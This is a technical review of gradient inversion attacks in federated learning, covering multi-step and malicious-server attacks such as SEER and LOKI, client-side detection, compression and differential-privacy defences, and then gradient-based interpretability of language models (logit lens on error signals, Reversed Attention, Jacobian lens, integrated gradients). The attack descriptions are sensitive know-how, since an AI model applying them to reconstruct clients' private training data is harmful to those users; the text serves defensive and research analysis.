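*A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows that a better model of local training changes the attack's result. The attack draws a curve between the client's first and last weights, computes the guessed images' gradient at seven points along it, and compares the weighted average of these gradients with the client's total weight change. It adjusts the curve and the images together. The table gives PSNR on small colour photographs.

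| How the attack models local training | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient at the first weights | 15.0 dB | 12.3 dB |
| One gradient on a straight path | 21.9 dB | 18.3 dB |
| One gradient on a curved path | 25.8 dB | 20.3 dB |
| Seven gradients on a curved path | 26.5 dB | 23.2 dB |

The attacks could guess the path because it was fairly simple. In a separate test with the true images, Ghosh and Bhattacharya found that after 100 steps, the best single gradient on the real path was only 0.024 in cosine distance from the average of all the gradients. Averaging two points on a fitted curve cut the distance to 0.008.

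In these results, a few local steps were not enough to stop a passive attacker. Eight steps defeated the older attack largely because it modeled the update incorrectly, not because the steps had destroyed the information. However, the new attack was tested on small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The 100 steps were also 20 passes over the same five batches. A client with thousands of examples could take 100 steps without repeating an example, and the attacker would then have to separate far more data. The attack also became less accurate when the client's images came from fewer classes.

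Badiya and colleagues found that their attack on vision transformers improved as the number of local steps increased from two to eight, but here too each client had very little data (16 images).

The LPIPS threshold of 0.1 also doesn't carry over between papers, because they evidently compute the measure differently. The 26.5 dB reconstructions in the table have an LPIPS of 0.149, so Du and colleagues would call them unrecognisable. Yet Guo and colleagues report a better LPIPS, 0.114, for reconstructions of only 14.9 dB.

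### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the participants' updates but no individual update. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on a random vector. One participant adds the vector to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Each update then looks random, but the vectors cancel in the sum.

With FedSGD, secure aggregation has the same effect on a passive server as a larger batch. If 100 participants each use 16 examples, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of 1,600 examples, apart from a scaling factor. The passive image attacks described so far have recovered far fewer examples from one gradient. But the sum can still reveal facts about the group, and attacks that use only averages, such as Shrikanth and colleagues' attack on text, still apply. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone doesn't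 stop membership inference, so developers typically combine it with differential privacy.

An active server has more options because it can send each participant a different model. Guo and colleagues describe an attack in which the server chooses these models so that the sum of the participants' updates reveals a target's update. In another attack, LOKI, the server gives each participant its own convolutional filters, which let it separate the participants' weight gradients after the summation. Participants could detect both attacks by comparing the models they received.

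### Compression, clipping and noise

Participants often compress their updates to save bandwidth. They can round each entry to one of a few values (quantization) or send only the largest entries (sparsification). Du and colleagues tested both methods, along with clipping and added noise, in a simulated system of 100 clients. When they rounded entries to two bits on a ResNet-18, the attacks failed and accuracy fell by no more than 5%. However, they counted a defence as acceptable if it lowered accuracy by up to 30%, which few developers would tolerate.

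Clipping, which limits the size of an update, had almost no effect on the attacks even when it badly damaged accuracy. This is expected if clipping only shortens the whole gradient, because attacks that match the gradient's direction don't depend on its length.

Even when compression prevents image reconstruction, gradients can still leak other information. Mo and colleagues found that 5% of a gradient's entries, or 1% from the most revealing layers, were enough to infer a lot about people's attributes.

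### Training stage and architecture

As a network learns to fit its data, its gradients shrink and become more alike, which makes gradient matching harder. Du and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers throughout 100 rounds of training. On one of them, VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Geiping and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from a deep, trained network, so Du and colleagues' conclusion that these attacks work "exclusively" in the early stages is too strong. Mo and colleagues also saw leakage fall during the first 10 to 20 epochs, then barely change up to epoch 100.

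Du and colleagues found that skip connections, which pass a layer's input directly to later layers, make a network easier to attack. At a given depth, these connections bring more information about the input into the gradients. Greater depth, however, makes the search more likely to get stuck. This may explain why Guo and colleagues found that a single image was harder to recover from ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from the shallower ResNet-18, although both have skip connections.

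Du and colleagues attacked GoogleNet and reconstructed images more accurately from the gradient of one early block, with 2.27% of the parameters, than from the full gradient. The LPIPS was 0.09 for the block and 0.20 for the full gradient, where lower means more similar to the original image. The full gradient includes the block's gradient, so its worse result came from the search, not from a lack of information.

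The conclusion that threats are limited also depends on which attacks Du and colleagues considered, and they focused their tests on gradient matching for images. They wrote that a passive server could calculate only single images exactly, and only from shallow networks, but SPEAR and the cascading attack recover whole batches. They also saw limited risks for language models, but DAGER recovers large batches of text from their gradients. The claim that researchers have underestimated leakage is also narrower than it sounds. The cascading attack's passive results come from single FedSGD gradients of untrained networks with a suitable first layer, so they do not conflict with the finding that gradient matching fails on a trained ResNet after many local steps.

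### Can clients detect an altered model?

Du and colleagues rank assumptions about attackers by how realistic they are. The most realistic is that the attacker knows the model, the gradient and the number of examples, because any server has this information. Knowing the distribution of the data, the client's training settings or its batch-normalisation statistics is progressively less realistic. The least realistic is that the attacker alters the model, because they think clients could easily notice.

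Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that active attacks can't be both highly effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions. If the server inserts an extra layer, client software that expects a fixed architecture will report an error or ignore the layer. If the server sets convolutional filters to copy the image unchanged, one entry in each filter will be much larger than the rest, which a client can check for.

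To check for less obvious changes, a client can compute the gradient of each example in a batch and compare the longest with the sum of the others. A high ratio suggests that the server has altered the model to isolate one example. But this test misses attacks that extract many examples at once. In one such attack, the ratio stayed near zero, below the alarm threshold of one.

The hardest attack to detect is SEER, in which the server trains the network's weights in the ordinary way, together with a secret decoder that it keeps. SEER can extract one image from a batch of 512 without leaving suspicious patterns in the weights or gradients. Wang and Li argue that it depends on batch normalisation, which makes each image's activations depend on the rest of the batch. This lets the network single out, for example, the darkest image in any batch. Without this dependence, the attacker has to choose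 a fixed range of brightness and hope that exactly one image falls within it. The chance of that can be as low as 37%.

Many newer networks don't use batch normalisation, and Wang and Li also expect several local steps to overwrite the server's changes. The 37% limit alone gives little protection, though, because if each of ten independent rounds had that chance of success, at least one would succeed with 99% probability.

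Wang and Li also propose a general test, which takes less than a second. Before normal training, the client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples and monitors the weights and activations in the most vulnerable layers. If their mean, spread or largest value changes abnormally, the client withholds its update. During normal training of a ResNet-18, the test's deviation score stayed below 4,000, while one attack raised it to about 100 billion. But the older ratio test catches that attack too, so this result is weak evidence that the new test would detect subtler ones. The attack by Gong and colleagues, published later, also leaves the architecture unchanged.

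### Measuring usable information by layer

The usable information that Mo and colleagues measure depends on the chosen family of attacks. It is the amount by which seeing the gradient improves the best prediction in that family. For an attribute p and a gradient g, it is the average of

log f(p | g) − log f(p)

where f(p | g) is the probability that the best attack gives the true value after seeing the gradient, and f(p) is the probability without it. Suppose half of the faces in a dataset have glasses. An attack that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 extracts log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits per face, out of a possible one bit. A better attack may extract more from the same gradient.

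For images, calculating the probability of the exact input isn't practical, so Mo and colleagues run an attack many times from random starting images and count how often the result is similar enough to the original, as measured by SSIM. They compare this with how often random images meet the same similarity threshold.

The experiments applied the method to three small image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet and VGG9) and a text classifier, using four image datasets and two text datasets. The attacks on images were three gradient-matching methods, and the attacks on attributes used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Gradient matching failed completely with the gradient of only one layer, so the image experiments measured pairs of neighbouring layers.

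| What the attacker wants | Where usable information was highest | Where it was lowest |
|---|---|---|
| The image, from LeNet | First layers | Last layers |
| The image, from AlexNet or VGG9 | Middle layers | Last layers |
| A private attribute | First fully connected layer | Varied |

Attributes were easiest to infer where the network had combined simple features, such as colours and edges, into more abstract ones but had not yet reduced them to a class prediction.

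The pattern for images depends partly on the attack. With iDLG alone, which minimizes the squared distance between gradients, leakage generally fell from the first layers to the last in all three networks. The exact methods described earlier can recover a fully connected layer's input from that layer's gradient alone. The failure with single layers is therefore a limit of gradient matching and does not prove that those gradients contain too little information.

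To check their results without running attacks, Mo and colleagues calculated how strongly each layer's gradient changes when the input changes slightly. Where it hardly changes, different inputs often produce nearly the same gradient. This sensitivity varied across layers in broadly the same way as the attack results. Their results suggest that participants could protect some layers more than others. Noise in the first layers hid images better, while noise in the last layers could hide attributes better.

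### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record, whatever attack they use. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ allows a small departure from the rule. The usual way to train under this guarantee is DP-SGD, which computes a separate gradient for each example, clips any gradient longer than a set length a to that length, adds the gradients together, and adds normally distributed noise to every entry. Clipping limits how much any example can change the sum, so a known amount of noise can hide the change.

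A simple bound on reconstruction follows from the definition. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one, which is equally likely to be any of k candidates. With δ = 0, an output can be at most e^ε times as likely under the true candidate as under any other. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's chance of naming the right one is therefore at most

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

| ε | Highest chance of picking the right record from 1,000 |
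|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 8 | 75% |

A non-zero δ adds at most δ to these probabilities. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε from successive rounds add up, so eight rounds with ε = 1 give the same guarantee as one with ε = 8. If the server adds the noise, it still receives the exact updates first.

The bound covers active attackers, because it holds for any model weights the server might choose. Wang and Li cite evidence that SEER can succeed despite differential privacy. This is consistent with the theorem and means the noise was too weak for the theorem to rule out the attack.

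*Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that the guarantee also limits how far an attacker can trust a convincing reconstruction, because it bounds the probability that the reconstructed record was in the training data. But *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) reports that two algorithms with the same ε can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. The paper therefore calculates limits on reconstruction directly from DP-SGD's settings, and its own attacks come close to those limits. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) computes a similar limit using Fano's inequality, which bounds how reliably anyone can identify one of several possibilities from noisy evidence.

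Other bounds concern how far a reconstruction must be from the original. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, derive that with probability at least 1 − 2δ (δ here is just a chosen failure probability), the distance is at least

s(√m − a₀√log(1/δ)) / l

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, m is the number of parameters, l is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change with the input, and a₀ is a constant. With a million parameters, s = 0.1 and l = 10, the distance is about 10. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, that corresponds to about 15 dB PSNR, which is poor.

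But the proof covers only attackers who find an input whose gradient exactly equals the noisy one, and it assumes that such an input always exists. When a network has more parameters than the input has numbers, nearly all noisy gradients differ from the gradient of every possible input. Real attackers look for the input whose gradient is closest, which filters out most of the noise. In the example, if the gradient responds to each pixel linearly, at the full rate of 10 and in a separate direction, that input would have a typical pixel error of only 0.01, or 40 dB, and would look almost identical to the original.

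*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) uses Fisher information, which takes this filtering into account. Fisher information measures how precisely noisy data can determine an unknown quantity. For the same kind of noise, a standard result gives a typical pixel error of at least s/c, where c is the root-mean-square rate at which the gradient changes with a pixel. In the example, this is 0.1/10 = 0.01, exactly the error of the closest match. This form of the bound assumes that the attacker's reconstructions are right on average for every possible image. Attackers who favour realistic images violate that assumption and can achieve a smaller error.

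### Defences tested only against known attacks

Adding enough noise to guarantee strong privacy often makes a model less accurate, so many researchers propose defences that disturb training less. They usually support these defences with tests against existing attacks, which can't rule out a better attack.

*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* proposes GHOST, a defence that changes the text before training. For each token, GHOST looks for others with similar embeddings but different meanings, then picks the combination of replacements that best preserves the model's internal activations. An attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly would recover only the altered text. The strongest attacks tested recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and the defence remained effective against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. But the paper gives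 no bound on what other attackers could recover. GHOST also deliberately preserves the features the model needs for its task, so the gradient may still reveal labels or other attributes.

Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, rank the channels of each chosen convolutional layer by their importance to the network's answers and add noise only to the top 10%. They add it to the high-frequency part of those channels' filters, meaning the rapid variation between neighbouring weights. They report unrecognisable reconstructions and accuracy close to that of training without a defence. They set the amount of noise with a formula from differential privacy, but the privacy guarantee doesn't carry over, because the client sends the other 90% of channels in those layers without noise. The method also leaves the fully connected layers unprotected, although their gradients can reveal activations exactly.

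Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that training still moves in a useful direction. The protected gradient always has the same cosine similarity to the true one, which could help an attacker find out whether a client trained on a particular record. If the client sends the gradient of a single example, the attacker can compute the record's gradient and check whether its similarity to the protected gradient has the expected value, which would rarely happen with a wrong record.

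## What do the error signals inside a language model represent?

Researchers who have a model's weights can ask what the error signals inside it mean. One approach is to translate error signals into tokens with the logit lens, a tool for reading activations that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens takes an activation h from any point in the residual stream and processes it as if it had come out of the last block:

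softmax(norm(h)U)

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and U is the output matrix, with one column uₖ for each token k. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and researchers usually look at the few most probable tokens.

The lens skips all the remaining blocks. This shortcut is poor near the beginning of a model but reasonable near the end, because each block only adds to the residual stream and the last few may change it little. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

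An error signal in the residual stream has as many entries as an activation, so the lens can process it too. Katz and colleagues believed they were the first to try this.

### Why the target comes out as the least probable token

The error signal at the logits is p − y. To carry it back through the output matrix, the backward pass multiplies it by Uᵀ, which gives

Σₖ pₖuₖ − uₜ

where t is the target. This is a weighted sum of token vectors. The target's vector has the weight pₜ − 1, which is negative, and every other token's vector has its own probability as its weight, which is positive.

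Suppose a model reads "Lionel Messi plays for" and a researcher sets the target to "Paris". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all token vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, except that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" have an inner product of 0.5. If we leave out the rescaling step, the lens scores each token by the inner product of its vector with the error signal.

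| Token | Model's probability | Weight in the error signal | Lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Paris | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

"Paris" has the lowest score, so the lens ranks it as the least probable token. Training subtracts the gradient, which reverses the order, so the update favours "Paris" most and "Barcelona" least. "France" also rises, but only because its vector resembles that of "Paris". The bottom of an error signal's list therefore shows what the update would add, and the top shows what it would remove.

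Katz and colleagues describe the target's vector as dominating the sum. Its weight, 1 − pₜ, is the largest, but the other weights add up to the same amount. The target's vector stands out when the model spreads its probability over many unrelated tokens, because their vectors partly cancel. But if the model is almost certain of one wrong answer, that answer's vector is nearly as prominent as the target's.

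The derivation also leaves out the final rescaling step. In many models, this step divides the activation by its size and multiplies each entry by a learned number. Its backward pass applies the same scaling to the error signal and removes the part that points along the activation. The vector that reaches the last block is therefore only roughly a sum of token vectors.

The output matrix also removes much of the detail in p − y. In the smallest GPT-2, it reduces about 50,000 entries to 768. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the part of p − y that the output matrix cancels. In five families of language models, that part had 95 to 99% of the vector's length. The surviving part is at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras it has about 14 to 31% of the original length. In Llama 3.1 70B, the target's entry was still negative in the surviving part. The next few entries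 were much smaller than before but still correlated with the originals, and the rest were largely noise. The extremes of a token list are therefore more informative than its middle.

### How the signal reaches earlier layers

The first error signal travels back both directly along the residual stream and through the layers. The derivative of all the blocks together is I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R collects every path that passes through at least one attention or feed-forward layer. Each earlier block therefore receives an unchanged copy of the first error signal, plus whatever arrives through R. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) uses this decomposition to analyse models that control robots, but it holds for any network with a residual stream.

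The copy stays at its own position in the text, so earlier tokens don't receive it when the loss depends only on the last token's prediction. The decomposition doesn't show which part is larger, and the contributions through R can reinforce the copy or cancel it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the target remains readable far from the output.

### What one update does to a feed-forward layer

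A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, the first of which produces the values of the hidden units. Each matrix's gradient is made of its inputs and error signals. Katz and colleagues used the lens to read the inputs of the first matrix and the error signals of the second, because only those vectors are the right length for it. For "Lionel Messi plays for" in GPT-2 medium, they read six vectors per matrix, one for each token, instead of 4,096 rows or columns.

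For a single token, let x be the input to the first matrix, δⱼ the error signal at hidden unit j, and η the learning rate. The update changes that unit's incoming weights by −ηδⱼx, so it adds a scaled copy of the input where δⱼ is negative and subtracts one where δⱼ is positive. If the same input arrives again, the unit's value before the non-linear function changes by −η‖x‖²δⱼ, so the layer responds more or less strongly to similar inputs. Katz and colleagues call this the "imprint".

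In the second matrix, row j is the vector that hidden unit j adds to the residual stream, multiplied by the unit's activation aⱼ. The update changes this row by −ηaⱼδ, where δ is now the error signal at the layer's output. With the same activation, the unit's contribution then changes by

aⱼ × (−ηaⱼδ) = −ηaⱼ²δ

Since aⱼ² can't be negative, the contribution of every active unit moves along −δ. When the lens ranks the target lowest for δ, this movement is towards the target's vector. Katz and colleagues call this the "shift". In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the lens decoded the first matrix's input at the word "for" as "Team" and ranked "Paris" lowest for the second matrix's error signal there. The update therefore changed the response to an input like "team", moving the output towards "Paris".

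The algebra holds for any two linear layers with a non-linear function between them, whatever kind of data they process. The experiments also show that, in a language model, many of the vectors involved resemble token vectors.

It also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with Adam, which scales the change in each weight separately. On its first step, Adam changes nearly every weight by the same amount, regardless of gradient size. The error signals are the same with either optimizer, but Adam's weight change isn't a simple sum of products, so interpreting the error signals gives a less accurate description of it.

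### What the lens showed in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Katz and colleagues took 100 prompts with new target answers from CounterFact, a dataset for testing edits to a model's factual knowledge. They ran one backward pass for each prompt on several sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama 2 7B. Outside the last layer, the rank of the first matrix's gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt in more than 98.5% of cases. In the last layer, the rank was one, as expected. These results confirm the algebra but don't tell us what the vectors mean.

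In GPT-2 xl, the error signal at the last token ranked the target among the least probable tokens in nearly every layer. The error signals at other tokens usually did too, although they don't receive the direct copy. Some error signals put a related word at the bottom of the ranking, such as "Macron" in GPT-2 small when the target for "Obama grew up in" was "Paris".

The results for Llama 2 were less clear-cut. For "Eddy Cue is employed by", with "BBC" as the target, "BBC" was the third least probable token in the last token's signal. For the Messi prompt, "Paris" was the second least probable, after an empty token. The most probable tokens were the answers that the update would suppress: "Apple" for the first prompt, and "Barcelona" and "Argentina" for the second.

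The size of an error signal matters as much as the tokens the lens lists for it. Most signals in GPT-2 xl were close to zero. The large ones were at the subject of the sentence in the first layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. The lens still produces a token list for a near-zero vector, but that list is close to the one for a vector of zeros, with "the" and "and" at the top and fragments such as "VIDIA" at the bottom. Rescaling these vectors before applying the lens made the target visible in more places. But a weak signal hardly changes the weights, so we learn little about what the update does from finding the target there.

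### An edit without a backward pass

If the error signal at the last token is mostly the negative of the target's vector uₜ, someone editing the model could skip the backward pass and use uₜ directly. Katz and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 xl. They ran the prompt once, recorded the input a to the second feed-forward matrix of layer 35 at the last token, and added ηaᵀuₜ to that matrix. They compared this edit with an ordinary gradient update of the same layer and with ROME, an established editing method, on 1,000 facts.

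| Method | Edited prompt gives the new answer | Paraphrases give the new answer | Accuracy on related prompts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 11.2% |
| Gradient update, layer 35 | 100% | 46.1% | 5.6% |
| Edit without a backward pass | 99.4% | 41.6% | 6.0% |
| ROME | 99.4% | 71.9% | 10.9% |

The shortcut is weak as an editing method. It fails on most paraphrases and roughly halves the model's accuracy on related prompts, while ROME barely affects that accuracy. Katz and colleagues also chose the layer and learning rate that gave the best results on this benchmark. They warn that such edits may only make the model more likely to output a word, without changing its stored knowledge.

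The result is more convincing as a test of their account. The shortcut resembles the real gradient update in all three columns, including in its failures, so the target's vector seems to stand in for most of what the error signal contributes at layer 35. That layer is in the last third of the model's 48 layers, where the account should work best.

### Reversed Attention

Feed-forward layers process each token separately, so their error signals don't show how an update would change the flow of information between tokens. To study that change, Katz and Wolf looked at the attention scores, which the softmax turns into proportions.

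Let Aᵢⱼ be the proportion of attention that token i gives to token j in one head, vⱼ the value of token j, and eᵢ the error signal at the mixture Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. If Aᵢⱼ could change by itself, the loss would change at the rate bᵢⱼ = eᵢ·vⱼ. But the proportions must add up to one, so raising one score lowers the share of every other token. The derivative of the softmax accounts for this. When the score sᵢⱼ rises, Aᵢⱼ changes at the rate Aᵢⱼ(1 − Aᵢⱼ), and every other Aᵢₖ changes at the rate −AᵢₖAᵢⱼ. Multiplying each rate by the matching b and adding the results gives

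∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − Σₖ Aᵢₖbᵢₖ)

These derivatives form a table with a row and a column for each token, like the attention proportions. Katz and Wolf call this table, multiplied by a constant, Reversed Attention. The update would strengthen links with negative entries and weaken those with positive ones. Katz and Wolf describe the signs inconsistently in places, but *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same formula step by step and confirms this reading.

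The numbers below are invented, for a last token that attends to three others:

| Earlier token | Attention A | b | Reversed Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Cherry | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| tomato | 0.2 | −2 | −0.40 |

The attention-weighted average of b is zero here, so each entry is A times b. The update would move attention from the line break to "tomato". Each row always adds up to zero, because attention can only move from one token to another. An empty cell doesn't prove that a link is useless. Since A is a factor in every entry, a link that the head hardly uses gets an entry near zero even if strengthening it would help a lot.

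*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the formula has the same form as a reinforcement learning update rule that makes an action more likely if it does better than average. Agarwal and colleagues add that attention and values reinforce each other during training. As a token attends more to a helpful value, the token's error signal influences that value more, which makes the value more helpful.

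Katz and Wolf's main example is the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" in GPT-2 small, with "tomato" as the target. In the forward pass, one of the heads with the largest Reversed Attention attended mostly to the line break at the start of the prompt, a common default. Its Reversed Attention was nearly empty except in the row for "of", where the main entry was for "tomato". The update would move the query of "of" and the key of "tomato" towards each other, so that "of" would attend more to "tomato". When Katz and Wolf changed the target to "cherry", the same head's main entry moved to "Cherry".

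### Do large entries mark important heads?

The tomato example shows what an update would change, but not whether the head matters to the model's answers. Katz and Wolf tested this by switching off every attention head and then restoring them one at a time, from largest Reversed Attention to smallest. They scored each ranking by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads restored, so a ranking scores higher if accuracy recovers earlier.

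The main comparison was with causal mediation, which ranks heads by changing each one's output and measuring the effect. This takes a forward pass for each of GPT-2 xl's 1,200 heads, while Reversed Attention takes one forward and one backward pass per example. The table gives scores for GPT-2 xl on tasks that the model must infer from one or five worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Causal mediation, 1 example | Reversed Attention, 1 example | Last layers first, 5 examples | Causal mediation, 5 examples | Reversed Attention, 5 examples |
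|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Middle item of three | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Next item in a series | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Capital cities | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Athletes' sports | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Reversed Attention did best when the prompt contained enough examples for the model to perform the task. With one example, causal mediation was often better. Much of the score also comes from depth alone. With five examples, restoring heads from the last layer to the first, without analyzing the task, matched or beat causal mediation on two of the five tasks. Reversed Attention beat this rule on all five, so it identifies something beyond depth, but its advantage over the rule was smaller than its advantage over random order.

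In another experiment, Katz and Wolf averaged the Reversed Attention of training examples and used it to adjust the attention in new prompts, without changing any weights. GPT-2 xl then capitalised words correctly in 94% of cases with no examples in the prompt, up from 0%. Doing the same with averaged forward attention left the score at 0%. The entries of Reversed Attention therefore describe changes to attention that produce the target answers, at least for short prompts with the same format and length.

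### A desired change, not a belief

Experiments with different targets are evidence against reading the tokens in an error signal as the model's hidden thoughts. GPT-2 xl completed "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of" with "Florence". When the target was "Paris", one head's Reversed Attention strengthened the link to "France" and weakened the link to "Italy". When the target was "Rome", it did the opposite. The forward pass was identical both times, so the model's beliefs, if it has any, were too. Similarly, "BBC" appeared in Llama 2's error signals because the researchers had supplied it, not because the model associated Eddy Cue with the BBC.

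The model's predictions affect error signals through the probabilities p, which is why "Apple" and "Barcelona" were at the top of the lists, but anyone can read those predictions more directly from the model's output. An error signal also shows where and how the model would have to change to produce the target. The related words and the positions of the large signals are more informative than the target itself, because the lens should find almost any target near the output.

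Using the model's own answer as the target doesn't solve the problem. As the model becomes certain of that answer, 1 − pₜ and the error signal both approach zero because there is little left to correct, even though the answer still depends on many parts of the model.

### Better lenses for early layers

Katz and colleagues left open whether error signals in early layers use the same directions for tokens as those in late layers. Later research on activations suggests they don't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which uses backpropagation to find a separate direction for each token at each layer.

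One method starts at the final residual stream instead of the loss and calculates how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ would change the final activation at the same and later positions. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix Jℓ. The direction for token k at layer ℓ is then Jℓᵀuₖ. *MicroLens* (2026) explains that this is the change at layer ℓ that most increases the token's score after passing through the layers above. It is therefore an error signal for a "loss" that consists of one token's score, and because it is an average, it doesn't depend on any particular prompt or target.

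The logit lens is the special case in which Jℓ is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens produced meaningful words where the logit lens did not, though its readings were still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. To check that the directions affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby". The model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

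According to *U-Space* (2026), ten prompts are enough for the lens to outperform older ones. The paper also reports that a variant called the R-lens gives clearer readings of early layers by changing the backward pass so that errors accumulate less. However, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the average mixes positions where the model does very different things, and proposes filtering out the noisy ones.

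These papers use the directions to read activations, but the same idea applies to error signals. If raising the score of "Paris" from an early layer means moving along Jℓᵀuₖ, an error signal at that layer could point exactly opposite to this direction and the logit lens might still decode it as nonsense. Comparing early error signals with these directions, rather than with the raw token vectors, would help show how much of the nonsense comes from the lens.

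### Training a model so that its gradients name its inputs

A model can also be trained so that its gradients are easier to interpret. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) add a second goal to ordinary training. They calculate the gradient of the usual loss with respect to each token's embedding, pass it through the output matrix, and penalise the model if the result doesn't identify the input token. They hope that such a model could work backwards from a harmful answer to the prompts that might cause it.

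They tested this on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, trained on simple children's stories. The task was to recover the beginning of a text from the rest, and the model did hardly better than one with ordinary training:

| Training | Original tokens recovered | Correct token in the correct position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| Best inverse variant | 22.5% | 2.5% |
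| Same variant, decoding the gradient alone | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The best variant decodes the token's embedding minus the gradient. During training, that embedding belongs to the correct token, so the model can probably meet much of the new goal without putting any information into the gradient. When the token had to be identified from the gradient alone, recovery almost completely failed.

The training may still have made the model harder to attack. Gabrielli and colleagues used gradients to search for nonsensical prompts that produce a given continuation. The attack's success rate fell from 95.9% to 82.8% against the best inverse variant and to 0.8% against another, a drop they could not explain. That other variant recovered only 2.9% of the original tokens, so its resistance can't come from gradients that can be used to identify the input. The training may instead have made the gradients useless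 for guiding the search.

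## Do input gradients show what a network relies on?

An input gradient shows how much a network's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For an image classifier, researchers usually take the derivative of the predicted class's logit with respect to every pixel and display the sizes of these derivatives as an image called a saliency map. In the worked example, the first logit is 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂, so its gradient is (0.3, −0.2) and the first input would look brighter than the second in a saliency map. For a language model, researchers take the derivatives with respect to each token's embedding and combine them into one score per token.

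An input gradient map describes only local sensitivity, which is how the output responds to tiny changes around one input, though people often take it to show what the network relied on. The difference matters especially for text, because a tiny change to a token's embedding doesn't turn it into another token's embedding. The map therefore describes the network's response to inputs it never receives.

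### From sensitivity to contribution

In a linear model without a bias, the output is a sum of products wⱼxⱼ, and each product is one input's contribution. An input with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is zero. Gradient times input extends this idea to networks by giving input j the score

xⱼ × ∂F/∂xⱼ

where F is the output. In the worked example, the scores for the first logit are 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to the logit of 0.8.

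Gradient-times-input scores can be badly wrong when the network isn't linear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

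Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids saturation by averaging gradients along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

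Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even if the network recognises an object because it is black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same answers but expect different pixel scales, 0 to 1 for one and −1 to 0 for the other. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores.

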